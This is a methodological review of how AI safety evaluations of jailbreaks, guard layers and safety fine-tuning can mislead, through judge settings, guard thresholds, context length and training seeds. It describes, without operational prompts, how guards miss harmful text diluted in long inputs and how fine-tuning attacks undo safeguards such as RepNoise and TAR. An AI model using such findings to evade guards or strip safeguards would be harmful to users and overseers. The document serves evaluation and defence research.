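They then measured the effect with two versions of Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. They counted an attack as successful only if all k verdicts were harmful. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the ASR by 15 to 54 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, came with ten verdicts per response.

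The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this effect. In the introduction, a higher judge temperature raises the ASR from a single verdict by up to 54 points. In the results section, it lowers the single-verdict ASR, and the 54-point figure is for ten verdicts. Simple arithmetic supports the results section, assuming the judge has a fixed chance of calling a given response harmful when sampling at temperature 1.

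| Chance of a harmful verdict at temperature 1 | Counted at temperature 0 | One verdict at temperature 1 | All ten verdicts at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100% | 95% | 60% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 35% |
| 70% | 100% | 70% | 3% |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 0.01% |

With a single verdict, a higher temperature removes some successes and adds others, so the ASR could rise or fall. With ten required verdicts, it removes many successes and adds almost none.

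The requirement for ten verdicts may also explain most of the 54-point drop. If the judge had a 91% chance of calling each response in the original 86% harmful, about a third of all responses would be judged harmful all ten times. With one verdict per response, the ASR would be about 78%, a drop of 8 points. Most safety studies take one verdict, so the effect in those studies is probably smaller than 54 points.

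The tested model's own temperature had no consistent effect on the ASR, changing it by at most 18 points. It is unclear how many requests that figure is based on. The results section refers to a test set of ten, but the appendix bases its confidence intervals on 1,000 requests and five seeds. With ten requests and five seeds, a rate near 50% would have a 95% interval of about 14 points either way, even if all 50 results were independent. With 1,000 requests, the interval would be less than 2 points either way. An 18-point change could therefore easily be chance if the test used ten requests, but not if it used 1,000.

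Judges should normally run at temperature 0, since randomness in the judge adds nothing to a measurement of the tested model. But this doesn't guarantee identical output from a hosted judge. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at temperature 0, the exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Outputs can differ in wording and still give the same verdict, so testers who want to know how stable their judge is should send it some of the same responses twice and compare the verdicts.

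### The wording of the judge's instructions

A perfectly repeatable judge can still give very different results under different instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's prompt, all with the same definition of harm. Some asked the judge to assess each claim in a response, and others asked for one overall assessment. Some also told the judge to act as a safety expert. Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied every version at temperature 0 to the same set of responses, in which six models had each answered 400 HarmBench requests once.

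| Tested model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

Much of this variation came from small changes in phrasing. Prompt versions that asked for the same kind of assessment and gave the judge the same role still differed by up to 20.1 points for DeepSeek V3.

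The wording of the judge prompt also changed some rankings. Under one version, GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Sonnet 4.6 (7.9% against 5.8%), and under another it had a lower rate (15.0% against 16.8%). DeepSeek V3 was the least safe model under every version. Both arms therefore need the same judge prompt, but when two systems are close, the choice of prompt can still change which one looks safer.

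The harmful rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests, so this variation alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. Copyright requests also produced much of the instability in Larsen's experiment.

Zhang had no human labels for these responses, so the experiment shows that the versions disagree but not which is most accurate. Reporting results under several prompts would show how much they depend on the wording, though it wouldn't correct an error that all the prompts share.

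### Equal accuracy but different errors

Even a judge with the same accuracy on two systems can make one look safer than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues show why with a short formula. Let α be the true share of harmful responses. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly labels harmful. Then

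expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, exactly half of each system's responses are harmful and the judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, but the expected ASR is 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. Those figures imply the following results for 100 responses from each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses labelled harmful | 38 of 50 (TPR 0.76) | 45 of 50 (TPR 0.90) |
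| Harmless responses labelled harmful | 8 of 50 (FPR 0.16) | 15 of 50 (FPR 0.30) |
| Wrong labels | 20 | 20 |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system. For system A, most are harmful responses it misses, while for system B most are false alarms.

If the judge had the same TPR and FPR on both systems, its errors would do less damage. The measured difference would then be

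(TPR − FPR) × (difference in α)

With system A's rates, a true reduction of 10 points would appear as a reduction of 6, which is too small but in the right direction. The direction can be wrong only when the error rates differ between the arms.

An intervention can cause such a difference by changing how a model writes. Suppose 20% of responses are harmful and the judge's FPR is 5%, both before and after a fine-tune. The fine-tuned model surrounds its harmful answers with apologies and warnings, and the judge's TPR falls from 90% to 60%. The measured ASR then falls from 22% to 16%, although the model is no safer. Longer answers could have the same effect if the judge overlooks harmful passages in them. Zhang cites work by Eiras and colleagues in which small changes in style raised judges' false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points.

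The bias can also make a protection look worse than it is. In their critique, Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that judges give more false positives on models trained with "circuit breakers", a method that disrupts harmful output, than on ordinary models. They also ran two widely used judges, from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, on 5,269,564 responses. The ASRs differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. The gap varied considerably even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B, so a comparison between a model and its own fine-tune can still have this kind of bias.

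Disagreement between two judges doesn't show which one is wrong, so researchers need human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 of them for responses from four open models under five attack methods. Judges' accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the topic, and often fell close to chance. But the human labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had marked as harmful. This excluded the many plain refusals that any judge would label correctly, so the results measure accuracy on difficult cases, not on a whole test set.

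The paper recommends correcting an ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its harmful verdicts that are right. This removes false alarms but doesn't restore the harmful responses that the judge missed. In the example above, the corrected rates would be 38% and 45%, still 7 points apart for two equally safe systems. Rearranging the formula gives a full correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

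This gives 50% for both systems. To use it, researchers need separate human labels for each arm, covering both the responses the judge called harmful and those it called harmless.

Beyer and colleagues propose checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. That would expose a judge that fails badly on one arm, but it might miss a smaller difference between arms. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each system in the example, the 14-point difference in FPR would have a margin of error of about 16 points. Four times as many labels would halve that margin.

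## Reported gains from guard layers

A guard layer can only stop harmful text that the model behind it would otherwise deliver. Its measured gain therefore depends on how often that model produces harmful text at the decoding settings used in the test, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a model without a guard gives harmful responses to 20% of harmful requests at temperature 1 and to 10% at temperature 0, and a guard catches 60% of the harmful responses at either temperature. A team could run the model with the guard and the model without it at either temperature, which gives four possible comparisons.

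| Temperature without guard | Temperature with guard | ASR without guard | ASR with guard | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 8% | 12 | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 4% | 6 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 4% | 16 | 80% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 8% | 2 | 20% |

If the team runs the unguarded model at temperature 1 and the guarded model at temperature 0, it will report a gain of 16 points. The true gain is 12 points at temperature 1 and 6 points at temperature 0, so the mismatch adds 4 or 10 points to the result, depending on which temperature the team wants to measure. If the temperatures are swapped, the guard appears to remove only 2 points.

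When the settings match, the guard removes the same share of whatever the model produces, so the reduction in points changes with temperature but the relative reduction doesn't. A mismatch distorts both measures. Let h₀ be the unguarded model's harmful rate at its own settings, h₁ the same model's rate at the guarded arm's settings, and c the share of harmful responses the guard catches. Then

reported reduction = h₀ − (1 − c)·h₁ = c·h₀ + (1 − c)·(h₀ − h₁)

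The first term on the right is the guard's effect at the baseline's settings, and the second is the artifact. The artifact shrinks as c rises because the settings affect the result only through what the guard misses. With c at 95%, the team would report a gain of 19.5 points, of which 0.5 is the artifact. With c at 10%, it would report 11 points, of which 9 are the artifact.

A fall from 20% to 10% is larger than most changes in single-response rates that Chouldechova et al. and others measured. If the unguarded rate fell only from 20% to 18%, the artifact would be 0.8 points, though it could be larger for any-of-K rates.

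Decoding conditions are easier to match when testing a guard than when testing a fine-tune, because both arms use the same model weights, so equal temperature settings give equal effective temperatures. If the guard screens only finished responses, the team can generate the responses once and count failures with and without the guard on that same set.

### The same guards at three temperatures

Howard and colleagues published a comparison that varies only the temperature. They designed a layer called refusal-gated decoding to stop high temperatures from weakening a model's refusals. For each request, the model starts a greedy response, and the layer compares the text with a list of known refusal openings after every token. If the text stops matching every opening, the layer discards it and samples a new response at the requested temperature. If the text keeps matching, the user gets the greedy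 refusal.

When the requested temperature is 0, both routes produce the same greedy response, so the layer's gain is zero by design. The estimand therefore has to include the temperature.

The team tested seven open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 2,650 requests from three public sets. The models should refuse 1,300 of these and answer the other 1,350. Each model responded to every request with ten seeds at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2, with a limit of 128 tokens, and three judge models voted on whether each response was a refusal. The main measure is the share of a model's greedy refusals that remain coherent refusals in the returned responses. At temperature 2, the layer raised this share from 91.9% to 98.3%.

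Every method used the same cut-offs and penalties on a given model, so comparisons within a model are like for like. The settings differed between models, partly out of necessity. At temperature 2, 99.97% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses were incoherent with its default top-p of 0.9, so the team used a different cut-off method for that model.

Howard and colleagues also tested existing classifiers that read only the request, including LlamaGuard-4 and the smaller Shieldstral. If a classifier flagged a request, the model gave its greedy response, and otherwise it sampled as usual. The gains below are averages of their published results over the 21 combinations of model and request set.

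| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy refusals kept with no layer | 96.8% | 95.1% | 91.9% |
| Gain from LlamaGuard-4, in points | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Gain from Shieldstral, in points | 1.7 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Gain from refusal-gated decoding, in points | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.4 |

LlamaGuard-4's gain is about four times as large at temperature 2 as at temperature 1, although it screened the same requests each time. If a team had run the unguarded models at temperature 2 and the guarded ones at temperature 1, LlamaGuard-4 would have appeared to add 5.8 points. With the temperatures swapped, it would have appeared to subtract 1.5 points, and the team might have concluded that the guard made the models less safe.

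The relative reduction also varied with temperature. LlamaGuard-4 prevented 27% of the lost refusals at temperature 1 and 43% at temperature 2, probably because the refusals lost at temperature 1 are mostly on borderline requests, which the classifier also tends to miss. At temperature 2, the models lose more refusals of plainly harmful requests, which the classifier flags. The fixed 60% in the worked example is therefore a simplification, and a guard's catch rate must be measured at each setting.

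Some of the refusals lost at high temperature are replaced by incoherent text rather than harmful answers. For Qwen3.8-27B on one of the request sets, the guard layer's gain rose from 2.2 points at temperature 1 to 12.2 at temperature 2, but up to 7% of the unguarded responses at temperature 2 were incoherent. Part of the 12.2 points therefore comes from replacing incoherent text with a readable refusal. Howard and colleagues also report a measure that excludes incoherent responses, the share of requests refused under greedy decoding that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten responses. Averaged over the seven models, the layer cut this rate from 11.4% to 4.5% at temperature 1 and from 23.2% to 5.4% at temperature 2, so the gain still more than doubled with temperature.

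### What the user gets after a block

A guard can replace a flagged response with a stock refusal, cut it off partway, or ask the model for another answer. The choice affects harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The table shows Howard and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. TPC is a classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and SafeDecoding is the earlier defence that changes next-token probabilities.

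| Decoding and layer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no layer | 92.0% | 89.0% |
| Temperature 2, no layer | 86.3% | 88.1% |
| Temperature 2, LlamaGuard-4 | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| Temperature 2, Shieldstral | 92.3% | 88.5% |
| Temperature 2, TPC | 92.3% | 88.9% |
| Temperature 2, refusal-gated decoding | 92.3% | 86.4% |
| Temperature 2, SafeDecoding | 99.7% | 33.9% |

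SafeDecoding has clearly the best results on the harmful requests, but it also makes the model refuse most of the harmless ones. *SoK* (2025), a review of guard layers, accordingly assesses their usefulness and efficiency as well as their security.

The classifiers seem to barely reduce the share of harmless requests answered here because a flagged request still gets the model's greedy answer. TPC flagged 75 of the 97 requests that Llama would have answered under greedy decoding, and at least 67 of those 75 were harmless. If the layer had refused every flagged request, as a blocking guard would, Llama could have answered at most 33% of the harmless requests instead of 88.9%, even with the same classifier and verdicts. The classifier's threshold was 0.5, and a higher one would have flagged fewer requests.

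Refusal-gated decoding also has a drawback, though a smaller one. A request gets an answer only if the greedy attempt isn't recognised as a refusal and the sampled response doesn't refuse either, so the model has two chances to refuse. For Gemma-4-E4B on the same request set, the layer raised refusals of harmful requests from 94.1% to 96.8% but lowered answers to harmless ones from 76.6% to 68.5%. The classifiers have a less visible drawback, because they send many harmless requests to greedy decoding and remove the variety that the operator chose a high temperature to get. Refusal-gated decoding kept ordinary sampling for at least 98.1% of the requests that the models would have answered under greedy decoding.

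When a guard checks a response as the model writes it, the user may see part of the response before the guard stops it. The guard in *FreoStream* (2026) judges each token without seeing what comes next, and generation stops at the first unsafe verdict. *SentGuard* (2026) checks the text sentence by sentence, and its early stops saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per unsafe response, depending on the benchmark. An evaluation that counts every stopped response as safe ignores any harmful text the user saw before the stop. The same guard may get a higher attack success rate if the judge reads that text.

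### How much text the guard reads

Guards have input limits, and text beyond the limit doesn't affect the verdict. *GenTel-Safe* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors with limits of 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens. Some did worse at 256 than at 128, most improved at 384, and little changed after that. The researchers kept their attack templates to 60 to 100 tokens, so a limit of 384 covered most of the attack. They left out two hosted detectors because they couldn't change those detectors' limits.

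Later tests with much longer texts showed no such levelling off. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short safe and unsafe samples inside harmless encyclopedia text and tested 15 guard configurations on the result. As the total length rose from about 250 words to about 32,000, the share of unsafe samples caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 66% at 250 words, 38% at 1,000 and 14.5% at 32,000, while the best configuration at 32,000 words still caught 69%.

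Most of the decline came from dilution, since detection fell by only 18 points over the same range when Chen and colleagues filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe sample. Guards have trouble mainly when harmful content is a small share of the text, such as a few dangerous sentences in a long response. Raising the model's length limit could therefore lower the guard's catch rate. If an unguarded model is harmful on 20% of requests, a fall in the catch rate from 66% to 38% cuts the guard's gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. The effect could be smaller on real responses, which are less artificial than these padded samples.

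The position of the harmful text also matters when a guard truncates its input. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examined a detector whose text encoder reads only the first 256 tokens. In one task, each input had a long passage followed by a question and the answer to check. Truncation removed the question and answer from more than 60% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens long and from all longer inputs, so the detector evaluated those inputs without the answer it was supposed to check.

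Guards handle long text in different ways. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard trained on up to 2,048 tokens. It scores the start and end of longer responses separately, which covers about twice that length. If the model is allowed to write 8,000 tokens, the guard does not score the middle of a full-length response. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) divides the text into overlapping windows and flags the text if any window looks unsafe. This covers the whole text, but more windows mean more chances of a false alarm, just as more responses give a judge more chances to make a mistake.

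### Thresholds and the guard's own sampling

Most guards produce a score, and the operator chooses the score at which the guard blocks. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B has a "controversial" category between safe and unsafe, which a strict setting blocks and a loose setting allows. On the shortest texts tested by Chen and colleagues, the strict setting caught 87.9% of unsafe samples and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones, while the loose setting caught 56.5% and wrongly flagged 3.6%. With an unguarded rate of 20%, those catch rates would give gains of 17.6 and 11.3 points. The choice of setting would matter about as much as changing the temperature from 1 to 0 did in the worked example.

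Two guards with the same numerical threshold may still flag very different shares of harmless text. *PGuard* (2026), for instance, calibrates separate thresholds for each version of its guard, and for requests and responses. A fairer comparison sets each guard's threshold to give the same false positive rate, but some guards can't be adjusted that finely. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard that reasons before giving a verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were pinned at 0 or 1. With false positives limited to 1%, the guard, which could look strong at its default threshold, kept about 10% of its ability to catch harmful content.

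A threshold may also stop working as intended when the model behind the guard changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies this problem in detectors whose thresholds stay fixed through a model update. A team that updates its model and adds a guard at the same time can't assume the old false positive rate still applies.

A guard that is itself a language model also has decoding settings. *LPG* (2026) ran five guards on 200 texts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five seeds at each. For Qwen3-4B, which gives a short verdict, accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 0.05 points across the 15 runs. The version that reasons first had a standard deviation of 2.65 points on one of two benchmarks, because a different word early in the reasoning could lead to a different verdict.

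This variation is too small to explain the gaps between LPG's own guard and the other four, which were at least 7 points on the full benchmarks. But the analysis pools temperatures and seeds, so it can't show whether accuracy rises or falls with the guard's temperature. Its narrow confidence intervals also account only for the randomness of decoding. With 100 texts per benchmark and accuracy near 80%, the choice of texts alone adds a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

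### The guard's prompt template

A language-model guard also needs instructions on what to classify and how to answer. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested five guards with seven prompt templates, most of them taken from the guards' own formats. Each guard classified the same 1,445 prompts once with each template, at temperature 0.1 and a limit of 128 tokens.

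| Guard | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 |

Changing the template could change which of two guards looked better. ShieldGemma beat LlamaGuard by 10.2 points with the template written for a third guard, Prompt Guard, but lost to it by 10.7 points with a generic one. A guard's own template may not give its best result, since LlamaGuard did best with ShieldGemma's. Differences of about a point could be chance, because Young ran each combination only once, with sampling on.

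Some of the lost accuracy came from verdicts that the scoring software couldn't read. Nemotron gave no valid classification in 13% to 21% of its outputs, and two of the ten guards in Young's main test sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. Howard and colleagues count LlamaGuard-4's unreadable verdicts as safe, while Chen and colleagues always count unreadable verdicts as errors. If a model responded harmfully to 20% of requests and the guard's verdicts were unreadable for 15% of those harmful responses, letting them through instead of blocking them would raise the ASR by 3 percentage points.

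### From accuracy to a gain

Young and *LPG* both state the settings of the guards they compare. *LPG* used temperature 0 for every guard in its main comparison, with a limit of 512 tokens for guards that give a verdict directly and 8,192 for guards that reason. But both evaluations run the guards on a fixed set of texts and don't test a model's responses with and without a guard. Their results show how well the guards classify text but don't establish how much harm the guards would prevent.

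Suppose a model complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests, and an input guard flags 60 of the 100. If the guard's flags are unrelated to whether the model would comply, the guard will stop about 12 of the 20 harmful responses. It will stop none if the model would have refused all 60 flagged requests anyway, and all 20 if the flagged requests include every one the model would comply with. The guard detects 60% of harmful requests in each case, but it can reduce the rate of harmful responses by anywhere from 0 to 20 percentage points.

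*HE-Guardrail* (2026) deals with this by recording whether the guard let each attack prompt through and whether the model's response was harmful. It compares several guards with an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reports both the ASR and the share of prompts that passed the guard. For a guard that reads only the prompt, changing the model's temperature can alter the ASR but not the share that passed. If two evaluations of the same guard on the same prompts find the same share but different ASRs, the difference must come from the model, its decoding settings or the judge.

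## Reported gains from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the fine-tuned model has to generate new responses, and the team must match the decoding settings to those used for the original model. A guard layer doesn't require new responses, because the team can score one stored set with and without it. Training also adds randomness, because the order of the training examples depends on a seed. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different models, and one may refuse more than the other by chance.

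### Five training seeds at two temperatures

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada measured both kinds of variation in the same models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, without any safety-related questions. This training wasn't meant to improve safety. Earlier work had shown that it weakens refusals, and anyone testing a method to repair the damage has to use models like these as the baseline.

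The team trained each of the four combinations of model and data with five seeds for five epochs, saving a copy after each epoch. They then had the original and fine-tuned models respond to the 440 SORRY-Bench requests at temperature 0 and at 0.7. They used the benchmark's judge, at temperature 0, to determine which requests the models had fulfilled.

Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of fulfilled requests in all four combinations. The higher temperature raised it further in the Llama-based models, by an amount the researchers call small but consistent, and had no discernible effect in the Mistral-based ones. A ranking of fine-tunes can therefore depend on the temperature. For example, if a Llama-based model fulfilled 74% of requests at temperature 0 and 78% at 0.7, while a Mistral-based one fulfilled 76% at both, the Llama-based model would look safer at temperature 0 and less safe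 at 0.7.

The training seed could matter more than the temperature. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly for four passes fulfilled between 73% and 82% of requests, depending on the seed. Random sampling of the responses probably explains only part of that range, because even if 30% of the labels changed each time the test was rerun, sampling alone would typically spread five results over about 4 points.

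A range of 9 points among five models corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4. Two teams that each trained a single model this way could get results up to about 11 points apart, even with identical recipes and settings. If each team averaged five seeds, the gap could still reach about 5 points. These figures come from the widest spread in the study, so most comparisons should vary less.

The ranges for the two temperatures overlapped, and Fraser and colleagues point out that someone who had trained only one model might have reached a different conclusion about temperature. The overlap is weaker evidence against a temperature effect than it looks, because the same five models were tested at both temperatures. Comparing each model with itself removes the variation between training runs. If harmfulness rose in all five, for example, the probability of this happening by chance would be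 1 in 32.

Sampling without a min-p cut-off might also have shown a larger effect. The team used a cut-off of 0.1 at temperature 0.7. If the engine applies temperature first, this excludes any token more than about 1.6 logits below the most likely one. A request on which refusal led by 2 logits would then get the same opening at both temperatures.

When the researchers tested each model five times at temperature 0.7, results generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. Repeating only the baseline's test would therefore underestimate the noise in a comparison. The greater variation is also a reason not to apply flip rates from untuned models to fine-tuned ones.

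Fine-tuning through a commercial service gave the opposite result. Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on the same kinds of data, and the fine-tuned versions were safer on average than the original. They suspect that OpenAI had added its own safety measures, and the training job's log shows a check against the company's usage policies. If they are right, the improvement can't be credited to the training data alone, even when every decoding setting is matched.

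### A sweep of only the treated model

Some reported gains from fine-tuning are far larger than the spread between seeds. One example is PreSafe, a fine-tuning method for reasoning models that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*. In their tests, reasoning models refused much less often when they reasoned before answering. PreSafe first trains a small classifier to predict refusals by a safer model, such as the same model with its reasoning switched off. The classifier's refusal probabilities then provide an extra training signal, which pushes the reasoning model to decide whether to refuse before it starts to reason.

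The table gives the ASRs for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with either PreSafe or one of four rival methods. StrongREJECT has 313 plain harmful requests, and the WildJailbreak subset has 250 requests disguised to avoid refusal.

| Version | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| UnsafeChain | 51.8% | 62.0% |
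| SafeChain | 45.2% | 48.0% |
| SafePath | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| R2D | 16.3% | 65.0% |
| PreSafe | 5.4% | 18.8% |

The paper lists one set of evaluation settings (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and no top-k). If every model ran under them, decoding can't be a confound here, and PreSafe's gains of 60.6 and 45.6 points are correct for those settings, though they might differ at others.

Chen and colleagues then varied temperature, top-p and top-k on two PreSafe models. The attack success rate (ASR) generally rose with all three, and temperature had the largest effect. On WildJailbreak, the ASR rose sharply in both models above a temperature of 0.8. But the sweep didn't include models without PreSafe, so it doesn't show how the gain from PreSafe changes with these settings.

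Suppose PreSafe's attack success rate rose from 19% at temperature 0.6 to 40% at temperature 1. The gain at temperature 1 would then depend on the untreated model's attack success rate at that temperature.

| Untreated ASR at 0.6 | Untreated ASR at 1 | Gain at 0.6 | Gain at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 85% | 45 points | 45 points |
| 64% | 64% | 45 points | 24 points |
| 64% | 55% | 45 points | 15 points |

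The sweep of the treated model is consistent with all three rows. In the first row, PreSafe keeps its full benefit at temperature 1, and in the last it loses two-thirds of it. The last two rows seem more likely than the first, because an untreated model that already fails on most requests has less room to get worse. A high temperature can even lower the failure rate of a model that tends to comply. Determining which row is correct would require running the untreated model as well.

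A sweep of only the treated model is still useful. An operator who plans to run PreSafe at a high temperature can learn from it that the failure rate will be higher than the published one. The sweep also measures how much changing only the treated model's temperature would distort a comparison. With the invented figures above, a team that tested the untreated model at temperature 0.6 and PreSafe at 1 would understate the gain at 0.6 by 21 points.

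Comparing the sweep with the untreated rates in the main results does not fill the gap, because the sweep uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the main results use DeepSeek-V3.2. Chen and colleagues also report untreated rates from an appendix experiment judged by GPT-4o-mini, and these differ considerably from the rates in the main results.

| Untreated model | StrongREJECT, main results | StrongREJECT, appendix | WildJailbreak, main results | WildJailbreak, appendix |
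|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 66.0% | 70.9% | 64.4% | 79.6% |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 52.9% | 32.3% | 59.2% | 71.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 50.6% | 53.7% | 54.0% | 66.8% |

For the Llama model, the StrongREJECT rate fell by 20.6 points without any training. With 313 requests, resampling the responses would rarely change a rate by more than 8 points, so most of the fall probably comes from the judge or its instructions. On WildJailbreak, the second set of rates is 12 to 15 points higher for all three models. Subtracting a point on the sweep from the main table's baseline would therefore add that difference to the effect of temperature.

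### The same gain from a switch

In another comparison in the appendix, changing how the untreated 7B model is run reproduces nearly all of PreSafe's safety gain. For this comparison, PreSafe was trained on refusals the model itself produced with reasoning off, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. The last column gives the share of problems solved on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Version | StrongREJECT ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | HarmBench ASR | AIME 2024 |
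|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, reasoning on | 70.9% | 79.6% | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| Untreated, reasoning off | 3.1% | 24.8% | 11.2% | 19.3% |
| PreSafe, reasoning on | 3.4% | 24.4% | 3.8% | 46.0% |

PreSafe scores 67.5 points better on StrongREJECT than the untreated model in its normal mode, but slightly worse than the untreated model with reasoning off. Both comparisons are correct, but PreSafe's main benefit for this model is that it keeps the reasoning ability that turning reasoning off would remove. In the 14B model, PreSafe also lowered the WildJailbreak rate to 1.8%, compared with 14.5% with reasoning off, so training can achieve more than turning reasoning off.

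In the main experiment, the treated 7B model also refused more harmless requests, with refusals rising from 4.0% to 11.4%. Since the paper counts an attack as successful whenever the model fails to refuse, some of the drop in ASR could come from the model refusing more in general. But a 7-point rise in general refusals is far too small to explain a 60-point fall in ASR.

### Safeguards against later training

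*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest case of published safeguards losing their advantage after small changes to a test. It re-examined two safeguards for open models, whose weights anyone can download and train further. RepNoise, applied to Llama-2-7B-Chat, pushes the model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise, to prevent later training on harmful examples from restoring harmful answers. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is meant to stop later training from restoring knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Its developers measured that knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

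The original evaluation of RepNoise presented the harmful training examples in a fixed order and used greedy decoding, so every rerun gave the same figure. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and repeated the training with five seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five models scored almost as high for harmfulness as an undefended model after the same training. The published figure was genuine and fell within the range of the five runs, but the fixed order had hidden how much the outcome could vary.

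TAR's developers reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised WMDP accuracy to about 45%. With five seeds, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

Qi and colleagues made several other changes, most of them to the attack's training.

| Change | Part of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds for the order of examples | Attack's training | Both safeguards could fail in the worst of five runs |
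| Widely used training software | Attack's training | Attacks succeeded more consistently |
| Different learning-rate schedule | Attack's training | Attacks on TAR succeeded more consistently |
| Chat format, with answers taken from the full text | Evaluation | First version of TAR rose from about 25% to over 45% on WMDP |

The changes to training produce a different attacked model, so they test whether the safeguard withstands a slightly different attack. The last change affects only how the model is measured. It combines two alterations, since the original procedure scored the model by which of the letters A to D had the highest logit, while the new one also let the model write a full answer. The second version of TAR showed no such jump. However, it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense, and it scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for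 the undefended model.

Decoding was not the main factor in any of these results. The RepNoise seed experiment used greedy decoding throughout. Most of the TAR results come from comparing the logits of four letters, and temperature can't change which logit is highest.

The study itself has one unmatched decoding setting. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference between two sets of RepNoise results solely to the training software. But according to their appendix, the first set used greedy decoding and the second used sampling, at temperature 0.9 and top-p 0.6. The effect was probably small, because such a low top-p makes sampling nearly greedy. With two possible tokens, the less likely one can be sampled only if its logit is within about 0.4 of the other's. The mismatch also doesn't affect their main conclusion, since they tested the defended and undefended models with the same code in each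 set. But it makes the role of the training software less certain than the paper suggests.

### Searching for the strongest attack

Later work replaces a few fixed attacks with a systematic search. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, including five with published defences, against nine attacks that alter a model's weights or internal representations. For nearly every pair of model and attack, they tried 40 training configurations. They kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, provided the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%.

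Every model reached a score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The team also applied seven defences to three models of about 8 billion parameters. On two of those models, four of the defences left the average score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR's published version did better, lowering the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but it also lowered the model's score on the knowledge test from 0.45 to about 0.18. In early tests, models of 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as vulnerable as the smaller ones.

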